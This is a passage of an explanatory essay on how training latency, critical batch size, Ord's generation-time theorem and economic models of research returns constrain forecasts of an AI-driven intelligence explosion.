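| Chips, as a multiple of the starting number | Updates | Seconds per update | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 58 days |
| 8 | 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 15 days |
| 80 | 550,000 | 1.33 | 8.5 days |
| 800 | 505,000 | 1.33 | 7.8 days |

The last tenfold increase in chips saves less than a day. By then the run is almost as fast as more chips can make it, and the company needs a better method or faster chips to shorten it much further.

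Better methods have already reduced the number of updates training needs. In tests on models with about a billion weights, *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* found that the optimiser Muon reached a lower training error than the older AdamW after the same number of updates. DeepSeek used Muon for most of its model's weights. However, *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) derives a formula in which larger batches reduce the number of updates Muon needs only towards a fixed minimum.

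The critical batch size also grows during training. As a model improves, its remaining errors become subtler and take more text to measure. DeepSeek therefore started with small batches and enlarged them as training went on. Research cited in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training text, so larger runs can make good use of more chips at once.

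### Delays between chips

Chips have to exchange results many times during each update. Adding network links lets them move more data per second, but it doesn't reduce latency, the delay before a result arrives.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that even the smallest matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds on an A100, the chip before the H100. They allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication, including communication. In their simplified model, text passes through the layers in order and the corrections pass back in reverse, with two multiplications per layer each way. A model with 100 layers therefore needs 400 multiplications in a row, which take at least 3.6 milliseconds.

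At that speed, a million updates would take one hour, so latency didn't make training runs last for months in 2024. Each chip had so much arithmetic to do that a typical multiplication took 1 to 10 milliseconds, and more chips could still have shortened the runs. Min's limit of 0.56 seconds is far higher than 3.6 milliseconds, partly because Min's simulation splits each multiplication among at most eight chips. The maximum practical speed may therefore be much lower than the theoretical maximum until engineers find ways to divide the work further.

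Latency matters more as runs grow. Developers often enlarge the model and the training text in proportion, so a run with 1,000 times as much computation uses about 32 times as much text. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of computation, or 3.2-fold here, so the larger run would need ten times as many updates. If the critical batch size grows with roughly the cube root, as DeepSeek's researchers estimated in an earlier paper, the run would need only about three times as many.

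Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that in a three-month run on H100s, chips would start to spend too much time waiting for data at about 2×10²⁸ operations, roughly 100 times the size of the largest run at the time. Above about 2×10³¹ operations, latency would make a three-month run impossible with any number of chips. They warn that small changes in the assumptions can move these figures by a factor of ten or more.

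Newer chips don't automatically raise the limit. It rose about tenfold between Nvidia's V100 and A100, but fell slightly between the A100 and H100 for models that use all their weights on every token. The H100 could do about three times as much arithmetic, but its network and memory moved only about twice as much data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also estimated what better connections would do for the H100:

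| Hypothetical improvement | Largest efficient three-month run, in operations |
|---|---|
| None | 2×10²⁸ |
| Latency ten times lower | 1×10²⁹ |
| The fastest links between all chips, not just within groups of eight | 4×10²⁹ |
| Both | 5×10³¹ |

Lower latency alone raises the limit fivefold and faster links alone raise it twentyfold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold. Latency and link speed each become the main obstacle once the other has improved enough.

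Larger batches and models with fewer layers can help as much as better hardware. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the largest possible run grows with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. They assumed batches of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, while *DeepSeek-V4* reports batches of up to 94.4 million tokens and 61 layers. With those figures, and after adjusting for DeepSeek's model using only 49 billion of its weights for each token, the formula gives a latency limit about 45 times as high. This calculation is rough, since the batch size a developer chooses may differ from the critical batch size, but it suggests that better methods could raise the 2024 latency limit.

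### When text runs short

A shortage of text can make large batches less useful. Good human writing is limited, so developers may increasingly train models on the same text many times. Min trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights repeatedly on a billion tokens. The models trained with batches of about 262,000 tokens predicted new text best. Those batches are several times smaller than the standard size for a single pass through the text. Small batches make each update noisier, which seems to stop the model from memorising the text.

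With a short deadline, Min got the best result from a large batch on 64 chips. With a deadline four times as long, a small batch on 16 chips did better. Using extra chips to enlarge the batch can therefore make the final model worse.

Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text. To get nearly everything out of that text, the model would have to go through it 214 times, in 340 million updates. At 2.1 seconds per update, the run would take 22.6 years on about 6,000 chips. At 0.56 seconds, it would still take about six years. Min presents this only as an illustration, because the model is nearly 50 times larger than any in the experiments and the supply of text is more than 3,000 times larger. No company would accept such a schedule. In practice, a company would use larger batches or stop early and settle for a somewhat worse model.

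### Problems that resist parallel processors

The Serial Scaling Hypothesis of Liu and colleagues is that some problems are inherently serial. It is more about the problems AI systems solve than about how developers train those systems.

Their example is Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently. In a hard one, each number depends on others, so the solver has to fill them in one after another. A hundred easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard one, but only the easy ones go much faster with a hundred solvers.

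More formally, Liu and colleagues count a problem as parallel if a manageable number of processors can solve it in few steps, even when the problem is large. They call the rest inherently serial. Adding processors can sometimes reduce the number of steps in these problems too, but the number of processors needed then grows exponentially. The definition applies to a problem's hardest cases, so most cases in practice might still be easy to divide, and an approximate answer might be quick to find.

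Liu and colleagues argue that learning how to act is also inherently serial, because accurately estimating how well a strategy works requires playing it out step by step. This matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. If each attempt takes an hour and every update waits for a new set of attempts, a thousand updates take about six weeks, however many attempts run at once. Developers can start new attempts before an update is finished, but the model then learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself.

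### Ord's theorem about generation time

AI systems increasingly help build their successors, and each successor has to be trained before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease.

Growth models of this process often use the equation dA/dt = k·A^r, where A is now a measure of AI capability. When r is above one, A reaches infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, but a model with a singularity might still describe a period of ever faster growth well.

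The equation assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but real feedback happens in steps, which can last months in AI research. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to reach the microphone before it can be amplified again.

If each round takes a fixed time, no amount of improvement per round can produce a singularity, because only a finite number of rounds can take place by any given date. Suppose that each round takes a year and squares capability. Starting from 2, capability goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. After ten years it has 309 digits but is still finite.

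Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive rounds. Capability reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if both of these are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite number, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- Capability would eventually pass every level if the rounds continued forever. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

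If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has an upper limit, even infinitely many rounds can't take it past that limit. But if the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no upper limit, infinitely many rounds finish within that total time, and capability passes every level.

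A singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their total is finite. If the rounds take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, the times shrink towards zero and a million rounds take about 14 years, but the total grows without limit. There is then no singularity, even if the gains per round are enormous and growing. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the times are only slightly shorter, but infinitely many rounds take about 101 years in total. A singularity then happens even if each round adds a fixed amount to capability.

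So a forecaster can't recognise a singularity from accelerating growth alone. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but Ord shows that this pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity. Shrinking doubling times can mislead in the same way. In the yearly squaring example, capability doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at one year.

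The result also depends on what A measures. If A is the average time an AI system works before making a mistake, it becomes infinite when the system is perfectly reliable at a set of tasks. That might happen even if the system is still poor at everything else.

### Solomonoff's example, and a floor of three months

Ord illustrates the theorem with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to make computers faster. When computers become twice as fast, the AI researchers do too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the following ones take one year, six months, three months and so on. These times add up to four years, and computer speed passes every level before then, so both conditions hold.

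But the example assumes that researchers can build and install each generation of computers in ever less time. It also assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research, although Moore's Law has required more and more researchers. Suppose, then, that no round can take less than three months, because researchers have to train a model or manufacture a chip:

| Years from the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
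|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 | – | 512 times |
| 10 | – | 537 million times |

With the floor, growth settles at four doublings a year. It is now exponential and has no singularity, but speed still rises 16-fold every year. A floor limits the number of rounds per year but not how much each round achieves. If each round quadrupled speed, speed would rise 256-fold a year, and if that multiple kept growing from round to round, growth would stay faster than exponential. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth would eventually be linear.

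Ord considers a floor on generation times very likely, and sketches how growth might then proceed. At first, AI capability grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth accelerates. Once they can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and later it levels off as capability nears some upper limit. Ord also warns that a feedback loop could be dangerous without this acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast, the world would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

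### How short a round could be

Ord describes feedback loops of very different lengths. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing a better way to train the next model takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

The fastest loops can't simply replace the slow ones, because each fast loop improves only a small part of what makes AI research effective. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold while its weights stay the same will probably soon run out of useful changes. Ord expects that AI could shorten every loop substantially, but that each would still take some minimum time.

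Suppose a round consists of 30 days of research and the 58-day training run. If AI researchers cut the 30 days to almost nothing, the round still takes 58 days, and the number of rounds per year rises from about four to about six. If the company also uses eight times as many chips and the run falls to 15 days, it can complete about 24 rounds a year. Faster chips would shorten the run further, but the company would have to wait for them because chip design is a slower loop.

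One way to avoid a full training run in every round is to test ideas on small models and save the successful ones for the next large run. In 58 days, a team could do about 35 of the 40-hour runs one after another, each building on the results of the last. Methods can therefore keep improving while the large model trains, but the AI systems doing the research don't get smarter until it is ready.

The settings that work best in small experiments can also be wrong for a large model. After changes to the training method, Min found that a batch of 128 sequences worked best for models with 153 million and 474 million weights, but 64 still worked best for the model with 1.5 billion.

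Developers can also keep improving an existing model. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI capabilities can be improved significantly without expensive retraining. Ord likewise lists an AI system that adjusts its own weights as a possible feedback loop. Such updates might take hours or days instead of months. A model that improved by 5.5% every week would improve 16-fold in a year, as much as one that doubled every three months. It is much less clear that weekly updates could keep producing gains that large without a new large run.

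Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered in 2025 the possibility that AI systems might also find ways to train their successors faster. If each generation speeds up the training of the next by enough, an endless series of generations can take a finite total time. Ord reports that Eth and Davidson don't suggest anyone could continue such a series indefinitely.

All these methods could make the floor much lower, but the theorem applies however low it is. With a floor of one hour, at most 8,760 rounds fit into a year, so there is still no singularity. In practice, though, lowering the floor from three months to an hour matters far more than lowering it from an hour to zero. Ord suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and reinforcement learning.

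## Forecasts of automated AI research: what a ceiling changes

Some forecasters expect AI progress to speed up sharply once AI systems can do all the work of human AI researchers. A company could then run as many artificial researchers as its chips allow. If these researchers found a way to do the same work with half the computation, the same chips could run twice as many, and the larger team would look for the next improvement. Forecasters call this an intelligence explosion if progress keeps getting faster, and a software intelligence explosion if that happens without extra chips.

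Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the idea with an invented example. One artificial researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the algorithms, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling needs three papers, which the two researchers write in a month and a half. Every doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing down.

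### The condition for accelerating growth

Jones's equation gives the general rule. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms. With a fixed number of chips, the number of artificial researchers is proportional to A, so we can choose units in which R = A. The equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ·A^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is then δ·A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates as A rises exactly when λ/β > 1. Forecasters call this ratio r, the returns to research.

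Forecasters can estimate r before AI automates anything. If research inputs grow at a steady rate, A doubles r times each time the inputs double, whether the researchers are people or machines. Bloom and colleagues estimate that r is about one third for the US economy as a whole, and a feedback loop with those returns would die out. The forecasts therefore depend on AI research having much higher returns than research in general.

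An r above one also implies a singularity. Ord's theorem rules this out if generation times have a minimum, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that r must eventually fall below one as progress nears computational and physical limits. The singularity's implied date is still convenient for comparing how quickly growth accelerates under different assumptions.

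### What forecasters know about the returns

Eth and Davidson rely mostly on Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software, which use the number of researchers in a field as the measure of research inputs:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning Atari-style tasks from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

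They consider image recognition the most relevant of these, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4, so even there the data allow either outcome. In their Forethought report, they first guess that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software, then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips would stay fixed. In the past, researchers had more chips every year, so they could run more experiments and try algorithms that work only at a larger scale.

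*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how far such an explosion might go. Davidson and Houlden imagine that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research also needs computing power for experiments (C), so they write research inputs as L^α·C^(1−α), where L is the amount of thinking and α is 0.5. Since C stays fixed, the condition for accelerating growth becomes r = λα/β > 1. Their median values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, give r = 1.2.

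They reached that figure by adjusting the image recognition estimate of 1.4 several times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger hardware to explore | 1.7 |
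| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is reasonable, but several are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of one. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

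There is even less evidence on λ. Davidson and Houlden write that they are "not aware of good evidence" about it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses ¾, but for technology as a whole. Eth and Davidson's growth curves leave out crowding, which means assuming λ = 1. These values are assumptions about how well artificial researchers could work in parallel.

If forecasters already know r, a different λ doesn't change whether growth accelerates, since a higher λ implies a higher β. But it changes how quickly growth accelerates. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling takes 2^(λα(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. They assume that AI software now doubles every three months and that automation initially makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. If r stayed at 1.2 forever, A would reach infinity after about 7 months with λ = 1, 11 months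 with λ = 0.6, and 22 months with λ = 0.3. (In their own simulations r falls over time, so this never happens.)

### Letting the ceiling rise with the algorithms

These forecasts all keep λ constant, so progress in them can reach any speed, given enough artificial researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the 2025 model of the AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, in the same category.

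Trammell shows that no company could have enough chips to avoid a ceiling by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. Even if each weight could take only two values, a model with ten trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better once they know the results of earlier ones.

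To add a ceiling to the feedback loop, we can use the strict formula from the robot factory and let parallelization technology (P) improve along with the algorithms:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·min(R, P)^λ, with R = A and P = A^π

π is the percentage by which P rises when A rises by 1%. In this example, λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, so r = 1.5 and growth would accelerate without a ceiling. A starts at 1, and one unit of time is one divided by the initial growth rate. If the algorithms initially improve fast enough to double in a month, a unit is about six weeks.

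As long as π is no larger than one, P never exceeds R, so the equation simplifies to dA/dt = A^(0.5 + 0.75π). It has these solutions:

| π | A at time t | Time 2 | Time 4 | Time 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/(1 − t/4)^4 | 16 | infinite | – |
| 0.8 | 1/(1 − t/10)^10 | 9.3 | 165 | 9.8 million |
| 2/3 | e^t | 7.4 | 55 | 2,981 |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/8)^8 | 6.0 | 26 | 256 |
| 0 | (1 + t/2)^2 | 4 | 9 | 25 |

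With π = 1, the tools for dividing work keep up with the number of researchers, and A becomes infinite at time 4. With π = 0.8, A still becomes infinite, but not until time 10. With π = 2/3, A grows exponentially. With π = 0.5, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls.

The algorithms can improve very quickly even without an explosion. With π = 0.5 and an initial doubling time of one month, A rises 256-fold in just under a year. The rows of the table also have similar early values, so someone watching only until time 2 could easily misjudge which row applied.

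Growth accelerates in this model when r·π > 1. At Davidson and Houlden's median of r = 1.2, π has to be above 0.83, so growth doesn't accelerate if P grows even a fifth more slowly than the number of researchers. At r = 3, π only has to be above 0.33, so growth can still accelerate with a much larger lag. A slight lag in coordination tools therefore matters more to a forecaster who thinks r is barely above one than to one with a much higher estimate.

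Better algorithms may raise some parts of the ceiling and not others. AI researchers could write better software for coordinating themselves, but they couldn't reduce the delays in chips the company has already bought. In a forecast that holds the chips fixed, the part of the ceiling set by these delays hardly rises. Once the delays become the main limit, the bottom row of the table applies. Researchers could still work around them by finding methods that need fewer sequential steps.

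Davidson and Houlden do include one sequential step, the time it takes to train each new model. They assume that whenever progress becomes twice as fast, the company uses one doubling of its software efficiency to halve the length of training runs. Including this step barely changes their results. But they also assume that researchers can keep shortening the runs as far as necessary, even though reducing computation doesn't always proportionally reduce the number of updates or the delays between chips.

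### Trammell's three cases

Trammell distinguishes three outcomes, depending on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result after automation | Matching π in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs | An explosion, as in the standard forecasts | 1 or more |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier | A slower explosion | Between 2/3 and 1 |
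| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating | 2/3 |

The last column depends on how one measures the technological frontier, for which Trammell's essay gives no units. If the frontier were A, the slower explosion could never occur in the illustration, because research inputs also equal A there and P can't grow faster than one and more slowly than the other. The cases fit if we instead measure the frontier by the research inputs needed to keep progress at a steady percentage rate. In Jones's equation those inputs are proportional to A^(β/λ), which is A^(2/3) with these numbers, so P grows faster than the frontier whenever π is above two thirds.

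In the illustration, steady exponential growth requires π to be exactly two thirds, which looks like an unlikely coincidence. Such growth is much more plausible if P improves for reasons unrelated to AI algorithms. Suppose chip engineers and network designers raise P by a steady 20% a year, whatever the AI researchers do. Once P is the bottleneck, A settles at a growth rate of λ/β times 20%, or about 30% a year, so the pace after automation would depend on the people improving P.

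Trammell thinks the existing estimates of r are still useful. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, a software explosion won't happen in this model either. If they have improved faster, a forecaster also needs to know how quickly P can grow, which nobody has estimated. Improving P is itself a research problem with limits on parallel work.

A ceiling also changes forecasts that have no feedback loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that once AI does as much research as people, the effective number of researchers grows fivefold every year for a decade. With λ = ¾ and β = 2.4, the level of technology rises about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. A simplified version of this calculation gives a 33-fold rise, or about 280 years of progress. If P starts equal to the number of researchers but only doubles each year,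 the rise is 2.8-fold, or about 80 years of progress in the decade.

### The advantages of artificial researchers

In the illustration, every improvement in the algorithms counts as extra researchers. But companies can also use better algorithms to train smarter AI systems, and Trammell agrees that AI systems may develop good judgement about research much faster than people can.

Davidson and Houlden's method allows a rough estimate of how much this matters by converting gains in ability into the number of extra copies of the model that would be equally useful. They estimate that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers twice. About 1.5 of those doublings come from a more capable model and 0.5 from being able to run more copies.

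If a ceiling made extra copies useless but left the gains in ability untouched, research inputs would still grow as A^0.75, and growth would accelerate for r above 1.33. The explosion would fail at Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 but continue at 1.7. This calculation is rough because the conversion between ability and copies is based on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity, neither of which involved researchers smarter than any person. It suggests that an argument about headcount applies to only part of the forecast.

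A smarter researcher might also need fewer rounds of trial and error, much as a good simulator saves rounds in the robot factory. Such a researcher couldn't make a given training run finish sooner, though, so the advantage depends on how many experiments it can avoid.

AI researchers can also think faster. Davidson and Houlden's formula applies λ only to extra copies and not to extra speed, so it matters how a company divides the same amount of thinking:

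| 900 times the human thinking | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| 900 times as many researchers at human speed | 7.7 times |
| 30 times as many, each 30 times as fast | 15 times |
| The same number, each 900 times as fast | 30 times |

A long chain of reasoning need not be a serious obstacle. If a person would need a month for each of ten ideas, each building on the last, an AI system thinking 30 times as fast could work through all ten in ten days. But if each idea also needs a week-long experiment, the experiments alone take ten weeks, and thinking even faster would hardly help.

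Artificial researchers may also be so much easier to coordinate that the ceiling rises in a single jump, as Trammell expects. Suppose P is 100·A^0.5 instead of A^0.5. The ceiling then has no effect until A reaches 10,000 at time 3.6, when the percentage growth rate is ten times its starting value. At time 4, when A would have become infinite without a ceiling, A is about 256,000.

So a ceiling can prevent a singularity and still take effect too late to matter much to anyone living through the change. If software reached its own limits first, the ceiling would have no effect. Davidson and Houlden guess that the efficiency of AI training could improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion after full automation. If they are right, efficiency could improve far beyond a factor of 10,000, and a ceiling could slow progress in that range. But they consider this guess one of the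 weakest parts of their model, since it relies on comparisons with how people learn and on how much better than the brain a learning system could be.

Besides the greater variety that future agent teams might have, Trammell lists the advantage that AI models, unlike human employees, presumably won't leave to found a competitor. In some growth models, this would help research a great deal.

Finally, standard forecasts may be too low if AI improves coordination unusually fast, the possibility Trammell raised on Epoch AI's podcast. Suppose poor coordination has always been the bottleneck in some field, and P has grown half as fast as the number of researchers. An economist who compares progress with the number of researchers finds r = 0.8 and predicts that the boost from automation will fade. If AI then lets P keep up with the number of researchers, the true figure is 1.6 and growth accelerates.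 Trammell's more recent view, that research has usually lacked inputs rather than coordination, makes this mistake less likely but still possible.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

Another dispute is over what happens when there are many artificial researchers but no extra chips for their experiments. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers raised computing power as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some participants thought engineers would overcome the shortage of computing power, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth. Two thought it was easy for AI systems to produce ideas but hard to tell good ones from bad, which resembles the drug companies' problem of having many compounds and a poor test.

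Extra thinking could replace some experiments, because researchers could design them more carefully or run smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the extent of this substitution. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each includes the company's headcount, wages, research computing power, and the price of renting chips.

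Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period. If companies can easily substitute computing for researchers, they should have responded by using far more computing power per employee. In Whitfill and Wu's main version they did, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58. At that value, companies use about six times as much computing power per employee when wages double relative to the price of computing.

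Their other version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. Experiments on models close to the size of the latest ones need more chips as those models grow. If a company has ten times as many chips but its models need ten times as much computation to train, it can't run any more of these experiments. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking and experiments work only in fixed proportions.

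These two results lead to opposite forecasts. In the notation used here, with α for the weight on thinking, the conditions for a software explosion are:

| Elasticity between thinking and computing power | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above one | λ > β |
| Exactly one | λα > β |
| Below one | β < 0 |

Davidson and Houlden assume the middle row. The bottom row requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible and point out that, if it were true, even a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion.

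Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its computing budget between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data contain almost no information about what happens when it changes. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The main estimate has somewhat better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer so much.

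Davidson and Houlden cite a survey for the AI 2027 forecast in which AI researchers thought a tenfold cut in their computing power would slow their progress by 40%. That is a substantial slowdown, but much smaller than one would expect if experiments were the scarce input and nothing could replace them.

Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck and Trammell's ceiling can both make extra artificial researchers useless. In Whitfill and Wu's model, doubling both the researchers and the chips doubles research effort, which raises the speed of progress by a constant proportion. The limit is therefore a shortage of one input, and a company can remove it by buying chips, but buying chips would not remove Trammell's ceiling.

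Better tools can relieve a chip shortage too. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment that uses half the computation, they can run twice as many on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's conditions assume that automated researchers don't become better than people at learning from smaller experiments. If they kept improving at it without limit, the number of useful experiments they could run on the same chips could keep growing.

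### Tasks that only people can do

The standard forecasts start from the day when AI can do every part of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, instead assumes that people must always do some of the tasks, though their share shrinks as AI improves. That share sets the limit on research capacity described earlier. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, halving the human share raises the limit about sixfold.

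A software explosion then requires both the supply of automated labour and this limit to grow fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each as a rate of return, meaning how many times it doubles when cumulative research doubles, and both returns have to be above one:

| What has to grow | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of automated labour | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Limit set by tasks only people can do | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

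The estimate for the human limit draws on data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the leading models, this length has doubled every four to seven months. To estimate how quickly the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli combines this trend with data on how long different tasks take people.

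In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurs in 49% of cases. The supply of automated labour has the lower return in 80% of them, so the human tasks are usually not the main obstacle. The result depends most on how quickly AI systems become cheaper to run for a given quality of work, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

Tadepalli's model has a ceiling that better AI can raise, so it is closer to Trammell's argument than the earlier forecasts are. But λ is still constant, and automated researchers can work in parallel without limit on the tasks they can do. At Tadepalli's central estimate, a return of 1.07, the explosion would fail if P limited the automated labour and grew less than 93% as fast. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

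AI already does part of the research, so in principle researchers could check whether progress is accelerating itself today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the condition: the product of three numbers must exceed one. These are the return to research, λ/β in Jones's equation; how strongly research effort responds to better AI; and how strongly AI's abilities respond to better technology. There is almost no evidence on how research effort responds, because studies of AI's usefulness rarely measure capability suitably. A rough calculation from the last two years puts this response below the level needed for acceleration, though the response may rise as AI takes over more of the work.

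Even if growth starts to accelerate, the acceleration may not last. Suppose the smooth formula from the robot factory, E = 1/(1/R + 1/P), applies instead of the strict one. With r = 1.5 and P = 100·A^0.5, growth accelerates until A has risen 40,000-fold and research inputs are twice P, and then it starts to slow. An economist who estimated the returns halfway through the acceleration would find them well above one and could wrongly conclude that it would continue.
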